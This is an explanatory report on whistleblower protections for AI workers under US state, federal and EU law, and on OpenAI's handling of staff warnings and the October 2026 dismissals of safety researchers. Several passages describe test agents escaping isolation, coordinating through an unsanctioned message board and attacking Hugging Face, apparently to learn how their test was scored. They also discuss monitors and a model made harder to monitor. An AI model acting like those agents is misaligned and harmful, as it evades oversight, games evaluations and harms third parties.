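New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. OpenAI and a political fund that its president, Greg Brockman, helped finance had lobbied her to align the bill with California's SB 53. Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from the California law. According to San Francisco Public Press, the bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, resisted and preserved stronger provisions on accountability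 and liability.

New York did not adopt SB 53's whistleblower terms. It relies on its existing whistleblower law, which already covered dangers that broke no law. Most AI workers are better protected there than in California, because New York's law covers contractors, is not restricted to safety roles, and can apply to a danger to a single person. It would not help the engineer who told a nonprofit, though, because he would still have had to go to a supervisor or a public body.

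### How far the former staff influenced the law

The evidence of influence is strongest for SB 1047. On 18 June 2024, two weeks after the Right to Warn letter, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opened its analysis by quoting the letter's first three paragraphs. It also recorded that Wiener had agreed to expand the bill's whistleblower protections. The final version protected reports of dangers that broke no law, the change the signatories had said existing law needed.

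Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told The Markup that she helped add the protections because industry insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. Lawmakers knew about OpenAI's agreements largely because Kokotajlo had refused to sign one and Kelsey Piper had published them. Bauer-Kahan's statement and the timing make it likely that the former staff helped to widen the section.

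The narrower clause was already in the bill in March, so they did not create it. The idea of protecting technology workers who speak out was also older in California. Google employees had called for whistleblower protections in 2021. A state law that took effect in 2022 let workers discuss harassment and discrimination even if they had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Ifeoma Ozoma, who wrote a handbook for technology whistleblowers, co-sponsored that law.

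The link to SB 53 is weaker. Its sponsors argued that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know if a product was dangerous, and that contracts might stop them from reporting it. Saunders and Kokotajlo had said almost the same in their letter of August 2024, but the argument is obvious enough that others could have made it independently. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* credited the expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto. In the passages that San Francisco Public Press quoted from the group's June 2025 report, the experts praised corporate insiders in general for "surfacing misconduct" and recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

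*More on SB 53*, a blog post that opposed the bill's whistleblower terms and warned of "serious side-effects", gives AI workers more credit. It argues that such terms are common in AI laws because of the companies' own founding myths. The companies had always described their work as potentially catastrophic, so their employees became activists about it. This plausibly explains why lawmakers listened to people from OpenAI, but not why the law they eventually passed fails to protect contractors and most employees who see a danger that breaks no rule.

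## Federal bills and European rules

Congress has enacted no whistleblower protection specifically for AI workers. The main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025. It would protect more people than California's SB 53, and its protections would not depend on a catastrophe. By early December 2026, neither chamber had passed it. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, though probably not those who work for OpenAI in San Francisco.

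### What the federal bill would protect

Under the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), any current or former employee or independent contractor could make a protected report, whatever their job. The bill does not single out frontier developers, so a hospital worker could use it to report an AI system that misreads scans. The worker would need a reasonable belief that one of these things had happened:

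- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a lapse in security that could let someone steal AI technology as advanced as any then available.

LawAI regards the protection for reports of danger as the most important part because the worker does not have to identify a broken law. The security clause is also broad. William Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 would fit it almost exactly, and he would not have had to show that a theft was likely.

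The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal employees, where courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. She regained it in 2011. Federal employees can report such dangers to a newspaper, but the AI bill would not let AI workers do so.

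The permitted recipients are the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, and a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Someone in Saunders's position could therefore speak to a Senate subcommittee without having to wonder, as an employee relying on SB 53 must, whether it counts as a "federal authority".

In the earlier example, an OpenAI evaluator's managers restart a test with the same safeguards the day after an agent escapes. The federal bill would protect her for reporting this if she had reasonable grounds to think that the danger was substantial and specific and that restarting the test was an inadequate response. She would not have to predict more than 50 casualties. The engineer who maintains the payment systems could report it too, because the bill does not limit protection to safety roles. But he would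 still have no protection if he sent his summary to a nonprofit.

### Complaints, remedies and contracts

If an employer retaliated, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The worker complains to the Labor Department. The bill adopts the procedure from a whistleblower law for airline workers, which allows 90 days from the retaliation.
2. The department applies the same burden of proof as California's older whistleblower law, so the worker need only show that the report contributed to the punishment before the employer has to justify it.
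3. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, the worker can sue in federal court, where either side can have a jury. A worker who caused the delay in bad faith cannot.
4. A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

Gitau and colleagues describe the bill's time limit for suing as six years from the retaliation or three years from discovering the relevant facts, whichever is later, with a maximum of ten years. PolicyRisk's *S1792* interprets the same lines as setting the limit at the earliest of the three dates. Under either reading, a worker must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill doesn't allow more than the airline law's 90 days for that complaint, so someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer might lose the claim.

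Double back pay may also be less than a whistleblower's lost earnings at a company that pays largely in equity. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year in salary and $700,000 in equity that vests over the year, and she is out of work for a year before she wins. If "back pay" means salary alone, she receives $600,000 plus interest, less than the $1 million she would have earned, unless compensatory damages make up the difference. If it includes equity, she receives $2 million. Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is unsettled and want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

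Vested equity is better protected. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", so OpenAI probably could not exclude a former employee from a share sale for talking to Congress. This would close the gap that Jason Kwon left in his answers to senators in July 2024.

Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and no arbitration clause could keep a worker from seeking the remedies. OpenAI could not have used its old exit agreement to punish someone for reporting to the Justice Department, but it could still have given departing staff that agreement and seven days to sign it. Gitau and colleagues want to add a ban on contracts that discourage protected reports, modelled on the SEC rule behind the 2024 complaint about OpenAI. That amendment would address the exit agreements more directly than anything now in the bill, because a worker who believes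 a contract forbids her to report may never learn that a court would refuse to enforce it.

### From committee to the defence bill

Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Brian Schatz joined Grassley as original sponsors. Elissa Slotkin joined them that October. Two California representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, led the House version.

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, so he could not bring his own bill to a committee vote. Later in 2025, 22 groups wrote to the labor committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They included the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the National Employment Law Project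 and the National Consumers League, so support extended beyond groups focused on AI safety.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered independent contractors.

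The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists more than 200 amendments to the defence bill, including Grassley's, which the Senate ordered "to lie on the table", meaning that it could be considered later but was not adopted. The bill was still unfinished on 8 December, when Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the House and Senate appeared to be "on different paths" over what to combine with it. Whistleblower terms cannot become law through the defence bill until Congress passes it. If S. 1792 does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

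### Gaps and objections

Whistleblower groups support the bill but dislike some of its wording. Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to "failure to appropriately respond", a phrase they describe as unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. A worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. OpenAI could answer the evaluator's complaint by pointing out that it shut the agent down within minutes. Because the bill does not define an appropriate response, a court would then have to decide whether that was enough.

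The groups have the better argument about the phrase, because an unclear standard may discourage an employee from making a report that matters. Without the phrase, employees could report risks that the company had already dealt with, since every frontier model poses some danger. But those needless reports would go only to officials or managers, who can dismiss them.

Gitau and colleagues also want to protect people who work for outside evaluators. An AI company may give an independent organization access to an unreleased model without paying for the tests. The tester is then neither an employee nor a contractor of the AI company, and the bill's definitions probably leave her out. She might be the only outsider who knows that the company published only the favorable results. Their proposal would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

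Another gap is that the bill protects reports of federal violations but not state ones, and most of the rules written for frontier AI come from the states. The bill would not protect an employee who told the authorities that OpenAI had ignored its SB 53 framework, unless the breach also created a substantial and specific danger. The gap matters less in California, where the older whistleblower statute protects reports of state violations, than in states with weaker laws.

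The groups would also add:

- protection for going public if other reporting has failed or is futile, or the danger is imminent and serious
- a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise
- protection against retaliation through a worker's immigration or visa status
- fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation.

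A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a $200 million fine under the last proposal, compared with $10,000 under California's statute. Gitau and colleagues also ask for court orders that would protect a worker before her case is decided. The gap in protection may be smaller than they suggest, because the airline procedure already lets the Labor Department order reinstatement while an employer contests its findings.

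The proposal on going public would bring the bill close to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter. It would also revive the dispute with Charlie Bullock and others over disclosures to newspapers. The bill's sponsors avoided that dispute, which may be why the bill has met so little open opposition.

The whistleblower bill's problem has been getting Congress to act on AI at all. According to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, House speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September 2026 that his chamber would do nothing on AI before its election recess and warned against smothering innovation. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Neither objected specifically to whistleblower protection, but the bill needs floor time and a president's signature.

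### The Great American AI Act and state law

Obernolte also led a much larger proposal with Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had questioned OpenAI about its contracts in 2024. In June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft's plan to override some state laws had already brought Trahan significant criticism.

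The draft would write rules much like SB 53's into federal law and require large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors. Its whistleblower section offers the same main remedies as S. 1792 but appears to protect fewer kinds of reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Jay Obernolte's office, it bans retaliation against employees and contractors for "lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law". The summary does not mention dangers that break no law, which is surprising because Obernolte had sponsored a bill that covers them.

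The draft's other rules would partly make up for this by creating more violations to report. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike SB 53's, does not require actual harm. A company whose agent escaped from a test might therefore have to notify the government within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt, and an employee who knew it had not done so could report a violation. Unlike the draft, SB 53 and an Illinois bill, SB 315, require companies to tell covered staff about their rights and give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

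The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would not override generally applicable laws or laws about how people use or deploy AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to most affect SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois bill. S. 1792 has no such clause and would leave state protections in place.

It is unclear whether the override would cover SB 53's whistleblower terms. California could argue that the terms regulate employment, and a company could answer that they apply only to frontier developers and are part of a law about building models. If the company won, the San Francisco evaluator would lose her protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that broke no rule. Federal law would not protect that report either if the draft's whistleblower section is as narrow as its summary suggests. An engineer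 in New York would keep his protection because that state's whistleblower law covers workers in every industry.

The override is narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. The draft still met opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

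On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill developed from the draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records its referral to two House committees. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would require a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the government, to be set up within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Such a channel might help an employee hide her identity, but confidentiality alone does not prevent retaliation if her employer works out who she is.

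Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the hearing where Saunders testified, were pressing for a vote on a different bill, which would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. The programme could complement S. 1792 by giving the government more people who can evaluate a worker's report.

### Reporting a breach in Europe

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive required each member state to write its protections into national law. It covers breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, consumer protection and privacy. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, extended the directive to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026.

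The directive is stricter than S. 1792 in one respect, because it does not protect a worker who reports a danger alone. The worker must have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, which can include conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. However, the AI Act brings many dangers under the law by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. If an engineer found that a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and her company released it in Europe without dealing with the risk, she could reasonably suspect a breach of the AI Act. No American law forbade the same decision in June 2024.

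The AI Act applies less clearly to an accident during testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the Act. But the European Commission interprets the duties on the most capable models as applying throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run. A court might have to decide how far those duties apply to an unreleased model.

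The directive protects employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, volunteers, shareholders and people who work for contractors or suppliers. An outside evaluator would have a much better chance of protection under it than under either American text. Workers may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities.

Workers may also go public if they report a breach to the authorities and the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They may go public without waiting if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities will retaliate or do little about it.

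The EU directive is similar to what the Right to Warn signatories requested, but more precise. Unlike their letter, it makes an exception for urgent cases, such as a test cut short just before a launch. It also gives a court the final say on whether a whistleblower's belief was reasonable.

If an employer punishes someone after a protected report, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must prove another reason. National law must provide interim relief and full compensation. A worker does not violate a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and she cannot waive these rights.

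The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it anonymously to report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language and to answer follow-up questions through an encrypted mailbox. For the tool's first eight months, reports were secret, but the directive did not yet protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act. A report to the AI Office now qualifies for that protection in the same way as one to a national authority.

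An OpenAI employee in San Francisco could send a report through the tool, and the AI Office could act on it because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. But her main protection would be anonymity, because she could not count on the directive if OpenAI found out. The directive works through the laws of member states, and an American court would probably apply American law to her dismissal. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators as recipients, and California's older law protects only reports of breaches of American law. The 2016 immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only disclosures to federal, state and local officials, so OpenAI might be able to sue her as well as fire her.

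A colleague in OpenAI's Dublin office would have much stronger legal protection. Irish law implements the directive and also protects reports of danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger arises abroad. An Irish employee dismissed for such a report can receive up to five years' pay.

In 2025 OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks as one sign of a healthy risk culture. This promise is not limited to Europe, so an American employee could cite it if OpenAI punished her for giving such information, though she probably could not sue over it.

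| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | SB 53 (since January 2026) | EU directive and AI Act (since August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person covered | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, applicants, contractors' staff and others with a work connection |
| Content | Federal violations, security lapses, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose |
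| Recipient | Federal officials, regulators, police, Congress, or superiors | State attorney general, a federal authority, or superiors | The company, national authorities or the AI Office, and the public on conditions |
| Remedy | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Court orders, legal fees and probably damages | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |

### What prompted the bills

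Chuck Grassley himself linked his bill to OpenAI's contracts. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, opens its case for the bill with the "chilling effect" of AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements, and ends by mentioning his earlier letter to Altman. Stephen Kohn, who had represented the whistleblowers in the SEC complaint, endorsed the bill as chairman of the National Whistleblower Center. The connection from the contracts to the complaint, Grassley's letter and then his bill is clearer than any connection between former staff and SB 53. But the whistleblowers are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had worked on safety.

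Most of the other original sponsors also had some contact with the dispute. Schatz had led the senators who wrote to OpenAI in July 2024, and Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn had questioned witnesses at Saunders's hearing. The questioning alone proves little, since some of it was unrelated to OpenAI.

Their colleagues gave other reasons. Obernolte cited national security. Chris Coons's office (2025) presented the bill as an addition to his earlier efforts to make technology companies share information with researchers and the public, particularly his Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Grassley had been writing whistleblower law for decades. He and Senator Patrick Leahy wrote the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and in 2010 they complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under it. He might well have sponsored a bill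 for AI workers eventually, regardless of the terms in OpenAI's contracts.

The wording of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is weak evidence that the Right to Warn signatories influenced it. The signatories had wanted to protect reports of danger even when no law was broken, but the bill took its standard from a law for federal employees. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a long series of whistleblower laws for particular industries. Other AI bills had included similar terms for different reasons. Hansen reported for MeriTalk that Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 had some whistleblower protections, and that bill was mainly about discrimination.

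Supporters have often used the former staff's experience to promote the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in its account of the 22 groups' letter, recalled the employees who had spoken publicly in June 2024, and Sayidali and colleagues opened their case for stronger protection with Daniel Kokotajlo's choice between his equity and his freedom to criticize OpenAI. The former staff probably helped to bring the bill forward and gave its supporters their best example, but they had little visible effect on its terms.

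The former staff cannot have caused the European protection. The directive followed scandals such as the LuxLeaks and Panama Papers disclosures about tax avoidance. The European Parliament approved the AI Act, with its whistleblower article, in March 2024, two months before Kelsey Piper's first report on OpenAI's exit agreements. The code of practice came later and may be linked to the former staff, because Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, helped lead work on its safety chapter. However, there is no good evidence that the letter shaped the code's wording on retaliation.

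Congress responded faster to new warnings in September 2026, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks from AI. Within a week, Solender reported, lawmakers had started new bipartisan efforts and revived older bills. But Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote on their own bill, and lawmakers could act on the agents' break-ins without trusting anyone who had worked at OpenAI.

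## Whether staff can rely on company channels

American whistleblower laws generally let AI workers report to their superiors, but none is known to protect a disclosure to a private safety group. An employee whose concern does not qualify for legal protection may therefore be able to raise it only through the company's own channels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made written promises about those channels. At OpenAI, two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its contact with an outside investigator.

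### What the companies have promised

OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline when the Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024. It had announced its Safety and Security Committee only the week before, and VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted that many of the committee's members were current directors. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which lets staff go to their managers, the legal or personnel department, or the hotline. OpenAI forbids retaliation against them and confirms that they may go to government agencies.

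Anthropic's main promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, staff can anonymously report possible violations to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic promised to protect those who did, and to create a way to report concerns about that officer to the board.

Google's general code of conduct applies to Google DeepMind's staff. They can report suspected breaches of the code through an ethics helpline and violations of law to a government agency.

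The table compares what the three companies had published by the autumn of 2025 with the letter's four principles.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No bans on risk-related criticism, and no loss of vested benefits because of it | Partly adopted: it dropped its non-disparagement terms and its threat to cancel equity, but kept control over share sales | Partly adopted: non-disparagement terms may not stop anyone from raising safety concerns | Unpublished |
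| 2. Anonymous reports to the board, regulators and an independent organization | Partly adopted: a hotline, and freedom to approach agencies | Partly adopted: reports to one officer, or to the board if they concern that officer | Partly adopted: a helpline, and freedom to report violations of law to agencies |
| 3. A culture of open criticism | Partly adopted: staff may discuss risks publicly without confidential information | Partly adopted: staff may raise safety concerns publicly, within their duty of confidentiality | Unpublished |
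| 4. No retaliation for public disclosure after other processes have failed | Not adopted | Not adopted | Not adopted |

The lack of an independent organization is probably the most important gap. At all three companies, an employee who uses the internal channel depends on colleagues to judge her concern. She can also approach an agency, but she has to find the right one and may have to show that the company broke a law.

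Anthropic's channel is also narrow. The anonymous process in its safety policy was designed for reporting breaches of the policy, not for a researcher who thinks the company is following the policy but that the policy is too weak. She can still argue with her managers under her own name.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has made part of the second principle a legal requirement. OpenAI must give some safety staff an anonymous reporting channel and pass their reports to its directors.

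### The campaign for published policies

In 2025 AIWI started a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with backing from other whistleblower groups, lawyers and AI researchers. It asked frontier AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies in full, and then evidence of how well the policies worked. Of these companies, only OpenAI had published its full policy at the time. Anthropic later told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it would release a version of its own.

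Publishing a company's policy helps contractors, recruits and former staff, who often can't read it on the internal network. Current employees can read it there, but they may not want their employer to have a record that they opened the page. Outside lawyers can also look for gaps in a published policy, such as a ban on retaliation that covers reports of illegal conduct but not reports of dangers that break no law.

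Figures on how staff use the channels would be more useful than the policies, but harder to interpret. A company that receives 40 reports in a year may have more problems than one that receives 4, or its staff may trust the hotline more. It would help to know how many reports led to a change, and how many of the people who reported were still at the company two years later. But in a team of five, publishing even those figures could reveal who had complained.

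A published policy also can't settle a dispute over the company's unpublished rules. In October 2026 OpenAI accused the three researchers of breaking its rules on sensitive information, but it has not said publicly which rules it believes they broke, or how.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a cybersecurity test. ABC News reported that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

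OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Koch wrote the opinion article with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, and all three help AI whistleblowers and openly criticize OpenAI.

Two OpenAI employees had reportedly seen part of the problem months earlier and told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October, citing The New York Times. Constantin (2026) describes the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

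If the account is right, the two employees easily reached the executives in charge, who understood the warning well enough to answer it. The problem was that the executives weighing the warning also had a launch schedule to keep. Neither an anonymous hotline nor a ban on retaliation would have helped, but an independent recipient would not have had that conflict of interest. The episode is therefore better evidence for the letter's second principle than anything its signatories could cite in 2024.

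The executives' reply also fits William Saunders's testimony that OpenAI set release dates before deciding on the safety work. But outsiders tend to hear only about the warnings that came true. Executives at a company testing powerful models may receive dozens of complaints about monitoring, many of them mistaken or about minor faults, and they can't stop testing for each one. The decision would be easier to judge if OpenAI published what the two employees proposed and how long it would have delayed the tests. Rejecting a request for an extra week of engineering would be much harder to excuse than rejecting a request to stop all testing.

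OpenAI has since supplied some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. On 29 October, the date of the lawmakers' letter, it said that it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, enough time for staff to shut the agents down. The result may overstate how well the monitors work, because engineers who already know how an attack unfolded can design a monitor to catch it. The rate of false alarms matters too, since a monitor that raises alarms constantly would also have flagged the breach. Still, the replay makes it hard to argue that nobody could have noticed in time.

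The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the employees' warnings when it wrote to them on 31 August. Representative Greg Casar had led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August. He said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither company had sent enough information. OpenAI's omission was not a denial, but members who had asked about the break-in would have wanted to know that staff had complained about monitoring beforehand.

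### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a program manager on its safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The main events were:

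- 1 September: The Information, a technology publication, reported security concerns about a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model. The technique improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal.
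- September: OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
- 29 September: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".
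- 1 October: OpenAI dismissed the three, and The Wall Street Journal reported it.
- 8 October: The researchers published a four-page open letter denying misconduct.
- 9 October: OpenAI defended the dismissals on X.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, the three fired researchers wrote to three groups at OpenAI: the Mission Advisory Council, the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee. These are roughly the bodies that an employee with a serious concern would hope to reach. The public answer came from the company. Because the three wrote publicly and after losing their jobs, the letter doesn't show how these bodies would have treated a private complaint from a current employee.

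Both sides have given partial explanations, and they overlap less than one might expect.

| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A "significant breach of trust" and a pattern of violations of clear policies on sensitive information | They did nothing outside the mandates of their jobs |
| Contact with outside groups | It did not link the dismissals to METR. It reportedly suspected the three of passing on details of model designs. | Korbak says his communication with METR was the reason he was given. Balesni says he was told he talked too much to outside safety groups. |
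| An executive's email | No public details | Wang says this was the reason OpenAI gave her. She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. |
| The article about Astra | Reportedly the start of the investigation | They deny leaking the concerns it reported |
| Safety | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests |

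OpenAI's first statement referred to policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, as quoted from TechCrunch in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The word "accessing" would fit the complaint about Wang's email better than a leak to an outsider. OpenAI may therefore have had separate grounds for each person, though it treats the three as one case in its public statements. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies, but OpenAI did not identify the policies.

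Wang's explanation is the easiest to check. She says that OpenAI gave her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not finish doing so. According to Koch, she then opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI should have records of her request, when she opened the email, and her report. Dismissing her for this alone would look very harsh if the records match her account, but OpenAI's decision would be much easier to defend if they show that she read the executive's email repeatedly.

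### The Signal chats

The suspected leak reportedly involved Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him, according to Constantin's summary of the House letter. Free Press Journal attributes the chats to only "some" of the three.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would have good reason to use them, but so would anyone worried about losing a phone, and many people who work in security use them by default. Because the messages were deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether they contained model designs. A company might reasonably forbid staff to discuss its work in disappearing messages, because it may later need the record for an investigation or a lawsuit. OpenAI has not publicly said that it had such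 a rule or that breaking it was the offence.

Nolan reported that OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research in for six days after the break-in, so Greenblatt was not a complete stranger to the company, and some conversations between its safety staff and Redwood may have been legitimate. The important question is whether the three went beyond what the company had allowed, for instance by discussing Astra's design when the subject was supposed to be Hugging Face. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had good reason to protect it, since such details could help an intruder.

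OpenAI had other reasons to worry about leaks that autumn. Free Press Journal noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

The phone inspections may affect more people than the dismissals do. An employee considering the anonymous hotline has to believe that the company will not try to identify her. OpenAI was looking for the source of a news article, not a hotline user, and companies commonly investigate leaks. But an employee who has heard that security staff asked her colleagues to unlock their personal phones may not trust OpenAI to treat hotline reports differently. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who wrote an internal report, but OpenAI could reassure her by promising in writing never to do so.

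### METR and work with other companies

Korbak was the technical contact for METR's audit of the break-in. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, OpenAI told him orally, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that "talking to METR was my job".

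Both sides could be telling the truth. An employee can have permission to talk to an auditor and still tell it something the company did not want to share. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. But Korbak's role must have involved non-public information, because METR could hardly have investigated the break-in without it. Their denial makes sense only if it refers to information they had no permission to share. The dispute may depend on how clearly OpenAI had explained the limits to Korbak.

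Balesni was also seeking a commitment from several AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out steps in words before they answer, and monitors can search those steps for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper with Korbak and Balesni as its first two authors, urged developers to keep such monitoring possible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author.

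Koch writes that Balesni dealt with OpenAI's board and senior executives on the proposed commitment, so the company's leaders knew about the project. The researchers said in the open letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. That suggests he knew some of the material was sensitive and relied at least partly on his own judgement about what to remove. A manager who thought he had left in too much might call that a breach. A company that sends someone to negotiate with competitors would normally decide in advance what that person can show them.

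Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race towards systems that nobody could monitor. Two days later, according to Koch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's own report described as harder to monitor. Within a month, the company dismissed two of the most prominent advocates of monitoring. The timing gives the researchers' suspicions some basis. But OpenAI also had an obvious reason to investigate them, because they knew about the issue, cared about it and talked to outsiders. Neither point establishes who spoke to The Information.

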